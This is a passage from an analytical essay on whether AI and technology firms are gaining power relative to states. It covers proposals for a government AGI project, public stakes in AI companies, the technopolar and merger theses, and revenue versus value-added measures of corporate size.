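Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and some kind of government AGI project to be under way by 2027 or 2028. The leading AI companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He thought the project could stop short of literal nationalisation, with the companies working for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, or entering a joint venture with the government.

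He reasoned that a private company probably could not protect its models from Chinese spies, and that decisions about superintelligence would need a proper chain of command. He also expected hard choices about safety to arrive too fast for ordinary regulation. He thought a government that seemed inactive could still move quickly, as the United States did when it went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks. The Manhattan Project had also been slow to start. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the full effort began only in December 1941.

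The idea spread to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) reports that the commission formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". It also claims that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. If that is right, Bednar's independent companies may be free of their own government but exposed to China's.

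*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* accepts that AGI is coming and will be essential to military competition, but denies that a state takeover follows. *Against Aschenbrenner* argues instead that the forecast is "performative", meaning that it makes the dangerous world it describes more likely by presenting AI as a matter of national security. The commission's recommendation is the sort of effect one would expect if this were true, though it is hard to say how much Aschenbrenner influenced it.

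By December 2026 the predicted project had not appeared. The leading companies were still separate and competing, and OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, which is nearly the opposite of merging into a national effort. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that in September Trump rejected calls from AI executives to slow development, and the companies signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. The White House did compare its Genesis Mission, an AI programme, to the Manhattan Project. Adam Tooze, in *AI Is Not the New Manhattan Project* (2026, in Arabic), finds the comparison unhelpful because the main figures today are businessmen with huge conflicts of interest instead of scientists, soldiers and officials. Mint's *Sam Altman is no Oppenheimer* (2026) notes that the government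 started the atomic project, ran it and understood the science.

But the government has become far more assertive. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) described AI development as mostly private, with minimal oversight. In June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release. Around the same time, his administration ordered Anthropic to withdraw its most advanced models from foreigners, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI in talks with US govt for 5% stake* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026) says that OpenAI also agreed to limit a new model to government-approved partners. These events support the claim that states can make firms obey, but give less support to the forecast that the state will build the technology itself, although Aschenbrenner's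 deadline is still more than a year away.

### Stakes, funds and confiscation

The state has moved closer to owning companies by buying shares in them. By late October 2026 the second Trump administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or the right to acquire them, worth around 30 billion dollars in total, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* (2026). Most were in semiconductors, minerals and quantum computing. The largest semiconductor deal was for a 9.9 per cent stake in Intel, which cost 8.9 billion dollars in August 2025. By late October 2026 the stake was worth about 41 billion, down from a peak of 61 billion.

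Owning shares in a company does not necessarily give a government control over it. The government's stake in Intel came without a board seat. SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI* (2026) explains that in U.S. Steel the government received a "golden share" instead of ordinary equity, which lets it veto decisions such as plant closures. A state that wants to direct a company may therefore gain more from a veto than from a tenth of the stock.

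OpenAI's proposal would give the government money but hardly any control. In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Altman had suggested giving the government 5 per cent of the company, and that he wanted Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta to do the same. The shares would go into a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Congress would probably have to approve any deal. At OpenAI's valuation of 852 billion dollars, its stake would have been worth nearly 43 billion. *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026) noted that the offer could improve relations with the administration and head off public anger. Intel's experience may have encouraged the offer, since Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign days before the company agreed to its deal. Anthropic preferred payments to citizens financed by taxes on AI companies.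 Around the start of October, Trump said that he "might" take stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic.

Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much, with voting rights. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) sets out a one-time tax of 50 per cent of the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. It would apply to companies with at least 200 million dollars in annual AI sales, and any that also had other large businesses would have to split those businesses off. The president would nominate seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and they would vote the shares and block decisions that hurt the public. *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* (TAG24, 2026) gave the bill virtually no chance of passing, but that was before the Democrats won control of Congress in the November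 elections.

Sanders estimates that the fund would hold 7 trillion dollars and pay out 5 per cent a year. That is 350 billion dollars, or just over 1,000 dollars for each American. Where a company paid no dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to raise the money. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding each year, a stake of 50 per cent would shrink to about 30 per cent after ten years, so the public would gradually lose control. A crash would also reduce the annual payments, although Sanders says the public would lose nothing because it would have paid nothing for the shares.

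The Sanders fund would have the same conflict of interest as Hillebrandt's, and the conflict grows with the size of the stake. If a safety rule reduced the value of the companies by 10 per cent, the Sanders fund would lose 700 billion dollars, and each American would get about 100 dollars a year less. If the fund held only the 5 per cent stake in OpenAI and paid out at the same rate, each American would lose about 60 cents a year. A larger stake gives the public more control over the companies but also more reason to regulate them lightly. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake in any public company to 10 per cent.

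The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that cannot be left to oligarchs. Some readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so three days later he replied with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, which suggests giving the owners 20 dollars and bus fare. Ackerman is also alarmed that the industry is embedding itself in the security state. Someone who fears governments more than firms would answer that nationalisation would complete that process.

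Even the existing small stakes worry people who normally defend business against government. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (2026), Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, says that the "referee now has a personal stake in the teams". The government could favour firms it partly owns over their competitors. Congress authorised the 2008 bank rescues but not these purchases, and DeHaven expects the new Democratic majority to investigate them. Defenders of public control have this kind of correction in mind, though it would come after the government had bought the shares.

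A government can influence a company without owning any of it. In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive less than two weeks after removing him over alleged misconduct. Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) reports allegations that the board acted under heavy lobbying from the White House. Trump said he had felt strongly about Huang's return and that it was "probably not too late" for the government to buy part of Nvidia. The government had no stake in the company at the time, so a ban on public ownership would not have been enough to keep Nvidia independent.

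## The view that firms and states are merging

If the White House did lobby Nvidia's board to bring back its chief executive, it is hard to say whether the state or the firm gained more. Some writers therefore argue that technology companies and governments increasingly strengthen each other, at everyone else's expense, rather than compete for power. A police force that buys software to track suspects can watch more people, while the company that sells it gains income, data and a customer that would find it hard to leave. The people being watched have less protection from both, even though neither has taken power from the other.

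In the Indian Express, the researchers Sharma and Monalisa describe the merging of firms and states as public authority working more and more through privately built systems. Governments still claim to be sovereign, but they use tools built by companies to classify people and predict their behavior.

### Bremmer's revision

In 2021 Bremmer sketched three possible futures. Technology companies might take control of digital space and run it as one global system. Governments might reassert themselves and divide it in a technological cold war between the United States and China. Or the state might decline altogether, leaving technology companies to provide public goods. Each scenario had a winner, but in *The Technopolar Paradox*, Bremmer (2025) wrote that the outcome was "not quite any" of these and described a hybrid instead. He still held that the companies had gained power, and in his own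 summary of the essay, *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he maintains that the trends he had identified only accelerated.

Bremmer had also misjudged what some technology leaders would want. In 2021 he called Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen "techno-utopians", who expected technology to make the state obsolete. By 2025, in his view, some of them wanted to control the state instead. Social media grew with little help from government, but AI, rockets, biotechnology and quantum computing need public money or backing to reach a large scale. Rivalry with China made Washington more willing to provide that support, so influence over the government became more valuable. Bremmer also sees an ideological motive. Thiel wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and in 2023 Musk called, perhaps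 as a joke, for a modern version of the Roman dictator Sulla.

Bremmer compares Musk's move into government to a leveraged buyout, in which an investor acquires a company largely with borrowed money. Musk spent nearly 300 million dollars on the 2024 elections. President Trump then put him in charge of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new body for cutting federal spending, while Musk kept his companies. A Senate report estimated his gains from this arrangement at 2.37 billion dollars, about eight times what he had spent.

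Bremmer contrasts this technopolar United States with China, where the Communist Party has brought technology companies under its control since it turned on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2020. Other countries have to lean towards one or the other. Foreign governments hesitate to regulate American companies, partly because Washington may retaliate, so the companies have the state's protection without having to answer to it. Bremmer thinks the two systems are becoming alike in practice, since both put efficiency and control ahead of accountability and consent. But in an interview published as Folha de Pernambuco's *Chineses já batem americanos na área de energia*, he said he much preferred the American political system. Voters and courts in that system can still remove or restrain people, which matters a great deal to anyone who wants to reverse a merger.

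### Four ways of helping and harming

Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, offer a more systematic alternative to assuming that states and companies are in a contest. They sort dealings between states and AI companies into four dynamics, according to which side acts and whether the action strengthens or weakens the other. Within each dynamic, they look for political, economic and technical means of action.

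Singh and Reuel use the second Trump administration's AI policy as their example of a state strengthening firms. Trump repealed his predecessor's order on AI safety, and his representatives opposed restrictive international rules at a summit in Paris. He also announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to 500 billion dollars in American AI infrastructure by 2029. Singh and Reuel call Stargate a public-private partnership, but the partners they name (OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX) are companies, so the plan is better evidence of political support than of public spending.

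Their example of a state constraining firms is the European Union. Its Digital Services Act applies the strictest duties to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. These platforms must assess the risks they create, submit to outside audits and let users challenge decisions to remove their posts. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 6 per cent of its annual turnover.

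DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, is an example of a firm strengthening a state. Chinese rules require its models to reflect "core socialist values", and they do not answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The authorities have built the models into government services and surveillance systems. DeepSeek's success despite American limits on chip exports also gave China's leaders a propaganda victory.

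The case of a firm undermining a state is the weakest. Russian operatives used Facebook to interfere in the 2016 American election, and Singh and Reuel blame the recommendation algorithms of its owner, Meta, for helping false stories spread. But Russia set out to weaken the American state and used Meta's platform to do it. Singh and Reuel concede that it is hard to tell whether a company like Meta undermines states deliberately. A clearer example is that Facebook and Instagram carried dissent inside Russia, though the Russian state was able to end this by banning them in 2022.

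The framework is useful for describing a relationship that runs both ways, but it doesn't show which side is gaining power overall. Singh and Reuel have no measure of power and consider only the immediate effect of each action. In their example, a company helps a government with surveillance. The government becomes stronger at first, but over time it may come to depend on the company's technology to stay in power.

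### Owners as well as companies

Musk's role in Washington also raised the question of whether companies or their owners hold the power. In *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a forum of short essays in the *Review of International Studies*, Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025) argue that individual owners have become political actors in their own right. Maha Rafi Atal points to technology companies that issue two classes of shares. Suppose a founder owns 10 million shares with ten votes each, and other investors own 90 million shares with one vote each. The founder has 100 million of the 190 million votes, or about 53 per cent, with a tenth of the shares. The other investors cannot dismiss him even if his politics cost them money. This explains Zuckerberg's position at Meta better than Musk's at Tesla, which went public with a single class of shares.

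Some owners also want to govern territory. In 2021 the governor of Nevada proposed letting technology companies set up local governments, with their own taxes, schools and courts, if they bought 78 square miles of land and invested 1 billion dollars. He soon backed down after a public outcry. Atal compares such plans to the East India Company's rule, but says that today's owners have no armies and rely on the state to give them authority over the land they own.

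Erin Lockwood shows how a business owner can use a government's power for his own company. While DOGE was cutting foreign aid, the American ambassador to the Gambia pressed the country's communications ministry to license Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service. Lesotho promised a licence in the hope of goodwill from Washington. Starlink could hardly have put such pressure on a government by itself. Musk's prominence also made him vulnerable. Protesters who had no say over his government post called for a boycott of Tesla, and by early April 2025 its share price had fallen by nearly half from its December peak. The government responded by treating vandalism of Tesla cars as domestic terrorism.

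Alina Utrata argues that the new power lies in control of computer systems. DOGE suspended officials' logins and gained the ability to alter code in the Treasury's payment system, which handles money for pensions and medical care. Someone who controls such a system can stop a payment that Congress has approved without persuading any of its members. Foreign governments have accepted a similar risk by contract. Sarah Logan reports that Indonesia has moved its entire immigration service to Amazon's cloud, and that European attempts to build an alternative to the American suppliers have so far failed.

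Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler interpret the same events in the opposite way, arguing that rivalry with China has made technology companies instruments of American strategy. Apple tried to stay neutral by moving some production to India, and Trump rebuked it for not moving production to the United States. In their account, the owners who attended Trump's inauguration were submitting to the government.

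In the same forum, Drezner points out that companies rarely remain among the largest for long. None of the ten largest companies by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, and only one of the ten from 2000 was. Countries' positions are more stable, with eight of the ten largest by GDP in 1980 and all ten from 2000 still in the top ten. If this continues, a state that merges with today's leading companies will probably outlast them and find new partners. Drezner thinks that technology owners nevertheless want to control long-term policy because they believe that only they look far enough ahead to prevent human extinction. Several have funded research centres on existential risk. Hillebrandt, however, drew on the same tradition of thinking about existential risk to warn against corporate power.

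### Governments that could act but hesitate

In *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2026) gives a more cautious account, in which firms and states remain separate but need each other. She accepts that governments can compel even the largest technology companies to obey. A company cannot refuse to pay a digital tax or complete a merger that the authorities forbid. If a country bans an AI system, the company has to comply or leave. In her view, the open question is whether governments are willing to use this power against companies they need for growth and defence.

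Research budgets show the need clearly. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*, the US government put about 3.3 billion dollars into non-military AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded 109 billion in 2024. Investment covers much more than research, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but with a ratio of 33 to 1, private money almost certainly pays for most of the research.

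American companies tell lawmakers that regulation would help China win the AI race, and Bradford thinks this argument has made Congress reluctant to restrain them. The European Union, which has been more willing to regulate, is now simplifying its AI rules to improve competitiveness. As in Lindblom's account, governments fear losing investment, but here they also fear defeat by a rival state. The companies' influence over the government therefore depends partly on the rivalry. If the United States and China agreed to slow down together, warnings about losing the race would be much less persuasive.

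### Telling a merger from capture or state control

Atal sees owners capturing the state, while Taggart and Schindler see the state conscripting owners, so calling the result a merger doesn't establish who controls whom. A better test is who can dismiss, replace or overrule whom. If an owner can have officials sacked and their decisions reversed, and they have no comparable power over him, he has captured that part of the state. If the government can remove a chief executive, hire another supplier or cancel a company's decisions, and the company can only comply, the state is in control. In a merger, neither side could get rid of the other without severely damaging itself, or the same people would run both.

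Musk clearly did not gain lasting control of the government through DOGE, although his months there looked like capture. His team demanded access to agencies' systems and put officials on leave if they refused, but his authority came from the president. He left the government in May 2025, the month Bremmer's essay appeared. His post was limited to 130 days, so his exit doesn't prove that Trump dismissed him, but the two men fell out in public soon afterwards.

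Replacing Musk's company was harder. After he restricted Starlink's service to Ukraine's forces in 2022, Pentagon officials met several times and found that they could not even accuse him of breaking a contract. Jagannathan (2026), in *Techno-feudal giants worldwide have upended the state-corporation balance*, observes that China's Communist Party humbled Jack Ma but did not let Alibaba decline, and predicts that it will never allow the country's technology companies to lose their global power. In both countries the state found it easier to push aside a famous owner than to do without what his company supplied. This weakens the forum's emphasis on individuals and suggests looking for a merger in the state's reliance on companies' satellites, cloud services and software.

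Even there, dependence is often one-sided. Indonesia would struggle to run its borders if Amazon withdrew, but losing Indonesia's immigration service as a customer would barely affect Amazon. The term "structural power" already describes this relationship, so calling it a "merger" adds nothing. The American government and its main AI and defence suppliers come closer to depending on each other, because the companies also need contracts, export licences and electricity. The government's purchases of shares, which Bremmer mentioned in his interview, point towards state control, though a stake like the one in Intel, with no board seat, gives the government little power to overrule the company.

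The test works only when the two sides disagree. A company and a government that want the same thing may cooperate for years without either trying to overrule the other. An observer can't tell from that cooperation whether they could still separate.

### Whether the claim can be refuted

It is hard to think of an event that would count against the view as Bremmer states it. When a company defies a government, he can call that technopolar. When a government disciplines a company, he can assign that to the statist side of his hybrid world, and when they work together, he can say they are fusing. No event could contradict Singh and Reuel's categories either, because they cover every way one side can help or harm the other, but they are meant to classify events, not predict them. Utrata cites Swati Srivastava's argument that sovereignty has always mixed public and private power. If so, a mixture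 today is not evidence of change, and those who say that firms and states are *merging* have to show that public and private power have become harder to separate.

People who think firms and states are merging can best defend the claim by predicting that the two will find it harder and more expensive to separate. Suppose a ministry could move its records to a new supplier today for 50 million dollars, or 5 per cent of its yearly budget. If the ministry and its supplier are merging, that share should rise, perhaps to 20 per cent in ten years, and the supplier should also find it harder to give up the ministry's business. The prediction fails if ministries continue to change suppliers cheaply, or if suppliers continue to drop public contracts without much loss.

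Bremmer makes one claim that can be tested this way. He conceded in 2025 that technology companies' influence over Washington might not last, but argued that DOGE had damaged state capacity so badly that private companies might become essential to fill the gap. He will have been wrong if the agencies rebuild their own staff, but if they come to depend on contractors for the same work, the merger will have outlasted the alliance between Trump and Musk.

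If corporate and state power are merging at the public's expense, courts, legislatures and voters should also find it harder to overturn agreements between companies and governments. The Nevada plan is a small piece of evidence against this, since public opposition was enough to stop it. The voluntary accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026 will be a more important case, because no court can enforce it.

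### Keeping the two apart

If the danger is that firms and states are merging, the natural remedies are rules that keep public and private power separate. Breaking up companies or nationalising them would not address that danger. Bremmer's complaints about DOGE suggest three such rules.

Rules on conflicts of interest would stop people from holding power over agencies that regulate or pay their own companies. The usual remedy is for officials to stay out of decisions that affect their businesses. This would not have worked for Musk, because his companies make cars, rockets, satellites and AI models and deal with a large part of the government. The rules would have required him to sell his companies or decline the post. They would also need an enforcer who does not answer to the president, since a president who invites a donor into government is unlikely to enforce them against him.

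Limits on private access to government data would address Bremmer's fear that tax, health and immigration records could end up in a company's AI models. He wrote that there was no way to know whether Musk had already given such data to his AI company, xAI. A ban on access is stronger than a ban on misuse, because an inspector can check who opened a database much more easily than what went into training a model. Where a company has to handle the records, the government could keep them on its own machines and log every copy, since nobody can reliably recall data that has already left.

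The third remedy is to have more than one supplier for any function the public depends on. This costs more, because the second supplier has to be able to take over at short notice. It also protects against only some dangers. If Indonesia divided its immigration service between Amazon and Microsoft, neither company could shut the country's borders alone, but the US government might be able to put pressure on both. Many governments would find it hard to avoid American suppliers, because three American companies dominate the cloud market.

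Having several suppliers also makes it easier for the state to get round one firm's refusal to help with surveillance, so this remedy weakens one of the few private checks on the state. Atal argues that antitrust enforcement and public oversight of infrastructure last only as long as the administration that favours them, and she looks to more durable international rules on data, tax and capital. Utrata would go further and change how companies are governed. She draws on the political theorist David Ciepley, who notes that medieval kings chartered towns and guilds that elected their own leaders, while modern democracies charter companies whose workers have no vote. A company that answered to others besides its founder might be a safer partner for the state, and would have better grounds for refusing the state's requests.

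## How corporate power is measured against state power

The three views disagree about whether firms are gaining power relative to states. The best-known evidence that they are is a ranking by Babic and colleagues of the world's largest states by government revenue and its largest firms by sales. In 2016, firms took 71 of the top 100 places. Walmart came tenth with $482 billion, ahead of Spain with $461 billion and Australia with $421 billion. Hillebrandt relied on this list to compare the power of companies and states.

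### The ranking by revenue

Babic and colleagues took their method from Jeffrey Harrod, who had suggested treating a firm's revenue, minus its profits, as a budget like a government's. They preferred this to the usual comparison of firms' sales with countries' GDP, partly because a state controls only some of what its economy produces. They admitted that revenue is "a crude proxy for power or influence". In an article for the business site BRINK, they called the comparison "necessarily crude" but concluded that firms have about as much economic power as all but the largest states.

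The list has some odd results. McKesson, an American distributor of medicines, ranks just above Russia. India is level with Norway, and Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, does not appear. The list also includes 14 Chinese firms, and the Chinese state controlled all of them except the insurer Ping An. The revenue of a state-controlled firm such as State Grid, the national electricity company, is little evidence that firms are outgrowing states.

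Counting the states and firms on the list also hides how much larger the states are. The 29 states collected about 17.6 trillion dollars in total and the 71 firms about 10.4 trillion, so the average state took in about four times as much as the average firm.

The number of firms on such lists has not kept rising. The campaign group Global Justice Now, which makes a similar list, counted 63 firms in one year and 69 in the next. Common Dreams (2016) quoted its warning that "at this rate", giant corporations would entirely dominate the world within a generation. At six more firms a year, the last state would have dropped off the list in about 2021. But Global Justice Now's *69 of the Richest 100 Entities on the Planet are Corporations* (2018), which used 2017 revenues, still listed 69 firms.

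Babic and colleagues erred in the other direction when they forecast that firms would find it difficult to reach revenues of 500 billion dollars in the foreseeable future. Walmart's *Annual Report 2026* (2026) gives revenue of 713 billion for the year to January 2026, and Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon has also passed 700 billion. Inflation explains part of this growth, but it also raises tax revenue.

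### Why sales exaggerate the size of firms

Larks, the former equity analyst who criticised Hillebrandt, gave the example of a company that makes and installs solar panels. It buys materials for 20 million dollars and earns revenue of 100 million from selling finished systems. The owners then split it into a panel maker and an installer. The panel maker buys the same materials and sells its panels to the installer for 60 million, and the installer sells the finished systems for 100 million. The two companies now have a combined revenue of 160 million, although the same workers are making and installing the same panels.

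Value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms, avoids this double counting. The company's value added was 80 million dollars before the split. Afterwards, each of the two companies adds 40 million, so the total is unchanged. GDP is the sum of value added across an economy, so value added is the right figure to compare with it.

A popular list from 2000 compared firms' sales with countries' GDP and found that 51 of the world's 100 largest "economies" were firms. De Grauwe and Camerman (2002), in *How Big Are the Big Multinational Companies?*, corrected the comparison by ranking firms by value added, and the number fell to 37. Only Walmart and Exxon were in the top 50. The 50 largest firms together produced 4.5 per cent as much as the 50 largest national economies.

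These figures are old, and they were rough even then. Few companies published enough detail to calculate value added, so De Grauwe and Camerman assumed it was 25 per cent of sales for industrial companies and 35 per cent for service companies. For Walmart, 35 per cent looks too high. *Walmart FY26 revenue up 4.7%, unveils $30bn repurchase plan* (Vimal, 2026) reports revenue of 190.7 billion dollars in the quarter to January 2026 and a cost of sales of 143.6 billion, which is mostly what Walmart paid for its goods. That leaves about 25 per cent of revenue. At that rate, Walmart's value added for the whole year was roughly 175 billion dollars at most.

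People still measure companies' revenue against GDP, which counts only value added, although De Grauwe and Camerman corrected this mistake. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, divides Walmart's revenue by world GDP of 110 trillion dollars and concludes that the company makes around 0.6 per cent of it. By value added, the share is below 0.2 per cent. Fortune (2026) puts the revenue of the world's 500 largest companies at 43.1 trillion dollars, or more than a third of world GDP, although a Fortune newsletter (2026) gave the share as two-thirds. More than a third is the correct ratio of revenue to GDP, but it overstates these companies' share of world output. If value added is between 25 and 35 per cent of their sales, they produce about 10 to 14 per cent.

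### Walmart and Australia

Larks also used Walmart and Australia to show how poorly revenue measures power. Their revenues are now almost equal. Australian governments at all levels, together with public universities, received 1,073 billion Australian dollars in the year to June 2026, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Insights into Government Finance Statistics, June 2026* (2026). At 66 US cents to the Australian dollar, that is 708 billion US dollars, just below Walmart's 713 billion. At 70 cents, the rate assumed in the latest Australian budget according to Auscyclopedia, it is 751 billion, which is more than Walmart's revenue.

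The result also depends on what counts as the state. Australia's federal government alone received 717 billion Australian dollars (about 473 billion US dollars at the lower rate) in 2024–25, according to the Australian Government's *Final Budget Outcome*. This was 25.9 per cent of GDP (Read 2025, *Chalmers rides tax surge to 25-year revenue high*), which implies an economy of about 1.8 trillion US dollars, or about ten times Walmart's value added.

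Walmart has much less freedom than Australia in how it uses its money. Most of its revenue pays for the goods it sells, and its net income for the year was $22.3 billion, according to Retail Insight Network. Australian governments have large commitments too, such as wages, pensions and health care, but they can change many of these by passing a law. In 2025–26 their capital transfers rose by A$19.7 billion, and just over half of the increase came from a decision to forgive student debt.

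The Australian government and Walmart also raise money in different ways. Taxes supply 83 per cent of Australian public revenue, and people who refuse to pay them can go to prison. Walmart has to offer its customers something they want, and the about 280 million who visit its shops each week can leave if a rival sells the same goods for less.

Australia's parliament can ban a product or close the border to it, while Walmart can only lobby against such laws or adapt to them. Walmart's annual report lists new taxes, trade restrictions and changes in regulators' enforcement priorities among the things that could affect its results. At the time of Larks's comparison, Australia had six submarines, more than 100 combat aircraft, about 30,000 soldiers and around 40,000 people in prison. Walmart has no armed forces or prisons and relies on the police even to deal with shoplifters. Hillebrandt replied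 that companies can effectively keep people in modern slavery through their choice of suppliers. But this serious harm relies on governments failing to enforce their own laws.

Walmart has some advantages. It employs about 2.1 million people, operates in 19 countries and can move its orders from one country to another. But it has no shops in Australia, so the Australian government has little reason to fear it. Walmart matters most to the United States, where its main chain makes 68 per cent of the company's sales. Yet Walmart needs permission to trade in America even more than many American towns need its jobs.

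### Size, jobs and investment

A better measure of structural power is the share of an economy's jobs and investment that large firms provide, because this is what a government stands to lose. Brookings' *Global Goliaths* (2021) reports that American multinationals' share of private jobs and capital spending in the United States hardly changed in the four decades after the late 1970s, when many people feared these companies would take over the economy. In 2017, American and foreign multinationals together employed about a third of private-sector workers in the United States.

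The share of American multinationals' employees who work abroad rose from about a fifth in the early 1980s to about a third in 2017, which may make a threat to move production more believable. But companies that hire abroad often grow at home too. Of 1,058 American multinationals that expanded their foreign workforces between 2004 and 2014, 704 also expanded at home.

De Grauwe and Camerman found no sign that the largest firms were outgrowing the world economy. Between 1980 and 2000, the sales of the 50 largest industrial companies grew slightly more slowly than world GDP. Sales are less misleading for tracking growth than for ranking companies against countries, because double counting what firms buy from other firms affects the trend only if those purchases change as a share of sales.

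Hillebrandt's final figure put the revenues of the 500 largest American companies at 73 per cent of GDP. Fortune (2026) puts them at 21 trillion dollars, or about two-thirds of GDP, so the ratio has fallen somewhat instead of continuing to rise.

Profits have grown faster than revenue, especially in technology. The "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla) made a combined profit of 608 billion dollars in 2025, about 26 per cent more than the 484 billion that Fortune (2025) reported for the year before. Profits at the world's 500 largest companies rose by 14 per cent. So a few technology companies are growing faster than other large firms, even though large firms as a group are not outgrowing the economy.

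### Research and AI

A government that lacks expertise has to get it from someone else, so control of research is also a form of structural power. Brookings found that multinationals do most of the industrial research in the United States. But this finding compares large firms with small ones, and it leaves out research in universities and government laboratories.

Spending is one way to compare firms with the government in AI. Private AI investment in 2024 was about 33 times the US government's yearly budget for non-military AI research. That was before the Stargate data center project, so the gap has probably widened.

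The gap makes some states more dependent than others. The US government collected nearly 3.4 trillion dollars in 2016, so matching the 109 billion dollars of private investment would have taken about 3 per cent of its revenue, which is expensive but feasible. Greece's entire revenue that year was 93 billion dollars. Greece and most other countries could not build what AI companies have for themselves at any politically possible price.

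### Lobbying, taxes and regulators

Lobbying spending is the usual measure of instrumental power. By an older estimate, American corporations spend 3 billion dollars a year on lobbying, which is about 0.14 per cent of the 2.1 trillion dollars in profits that the Fortune 500 made in 2025. Hillebrandt pointed out that bank lobbying grew in the years up to 2014. These figures leave out undisclosed political spending and money for election campaigns, which AI companies also provide. More fundamentally, they measure effort rather than success, since a company may double its lobbying either because it has found a government willing to listen or because it is about to lose.

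Corporate tax rates come closer to measuring what governments have conceded. Their worldwide fall since 1980 is probably the best long-run evidence that firms have gained structural power, because governments often cut rates to attract or keep investment. Multinationals can also avoid paying these lower rates. In 2016 American multinationals reported nearly half their foreign profits in tax havens, where they had less than 10 per cent of their foreign employees.

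But lower rates do not have to make a state poor. Read reports that Australian federal revenue in 2024–25 reached its largest share of the economy in almost 25 years. Company tax fell by 0.9 per cent that year but rose by 5.6 per cent the next. Governments also keep more power over firms that cannot move, such as coal companies, which have to mine where the coal is. Queensland charged them royalties of up to 40 per cent when prices were high.

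State capacity is harder to track. Hillebrandt's figures for the staff of House committees and the Government Accountability Office end in 2005. Over the same period the Congressional Research Service, which gives lawmakers nonpartisan analysis, lost 20 per cent of its staff. All these staff helped Congress write laws and check on the government, so the cuts may have made lawmakers rely more on lobbyists for information. But the staff were not regulators, so the cuts do not show whether fewer people inspected factories or banks.

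Total public spending is no better a guide. Australian governments spent 6.1 per cent more on their employees in 2025–26, but that figure includes pay rises and covers teachers and nurses as well as inspectors. A useful measure would include the number of specialists at each regulator, how their number and pay compare with the industry's, and how many inspections they complete. Bremmer's claim that DOGE left American agencies dependent on contractors needs this kind of evidence.

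De Grauwe and Camerman tried to measure political power indirectly, by looking at how long companies stay among the largest. They reasoned that a company needs time to build political connections. About half of the largest industrial companies of 1980 had dropped out of the rankings by 2000, which suggested to them that corporate power is fleeting. The inference is weaker for companies that supply governments directly, because a contractor can fall far down the rankings and still run the only system a ministry can use.

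| Measure | Kind of power | Latest figure | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue of the 500 largest US firms, relative to GDP | Structural (weak measure) | About two-thirds (2026 list) | Rose to 73 per cent, then fell back |
| Value added of the 50 largest firms, relative to the 50 largest economies | Structural | 4.5 per cent (2000, old) | Flat or slightly down from 1980 to 2000, judging by sales |
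| Multinationals' share of US private jobs | Structural | About a third (2017, old) | Little change over four decades for American multinationals |
| Multinationals' share of US industrial research | Structural | More than half (2017, old) | Unclear |
| Private AI investment and US public AI research | Structural | Over 109 billion dollars against 3.3 billion (2024 and fiscal 2025) | Probably towards firms |
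| Lobbying by US corporations | Instrumental | About 3 billion dollars a year (2010s, old) | Spending up, effect unknown |
| Average corporate tax rate | Structural, partly instrumental | 23 to 26 per cent (2018, old) | Towards firms since 1980 |
| Staff of House committees and the Government Accountability Office | State capacity | About 40 per cent below 1979 (2005, old) | Down, but says little about regulators |

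### Where power has shifted

Firms have gained structural power where they can move their profits or where they own something governments cannot easily replace, such as the computing infrastructure for advanced AI. They have not clearly gained it by becoming a larger part of the economy. The argument that firms are outgrowing states should therefore rest on mobility and dependence, as Lindblom's and Bremmer's arguments do, and not on revenue.

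None of these measures shows that coercive power has shifted. Governments' willingness to use it against firms they depend on may have changed, but a ranking by revenue would not show that.

Researchers can measure instrumental power only partly, because they can add up what companies spend but rarely know what would have happened without that spending. Structural power is hard to measure because researchers lack evidence of the reforms that officials never proposed. Discursive power is the hardest to measure. A survey can estimate how many people believe that regulating AI would let China win, but it cannot easily show how many believe it because a company told them so.

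## Who gives way when a firm and a state clash

Open conflicts test relative power more directly than revenue or lobbying figures do, because the two sides want incompatible things and outsiders can see who gives way. The best-documented recent case is the dispute between Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Two lawsuits put private emails and an internal memo on the public record.

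### Two limits on the use of Claude

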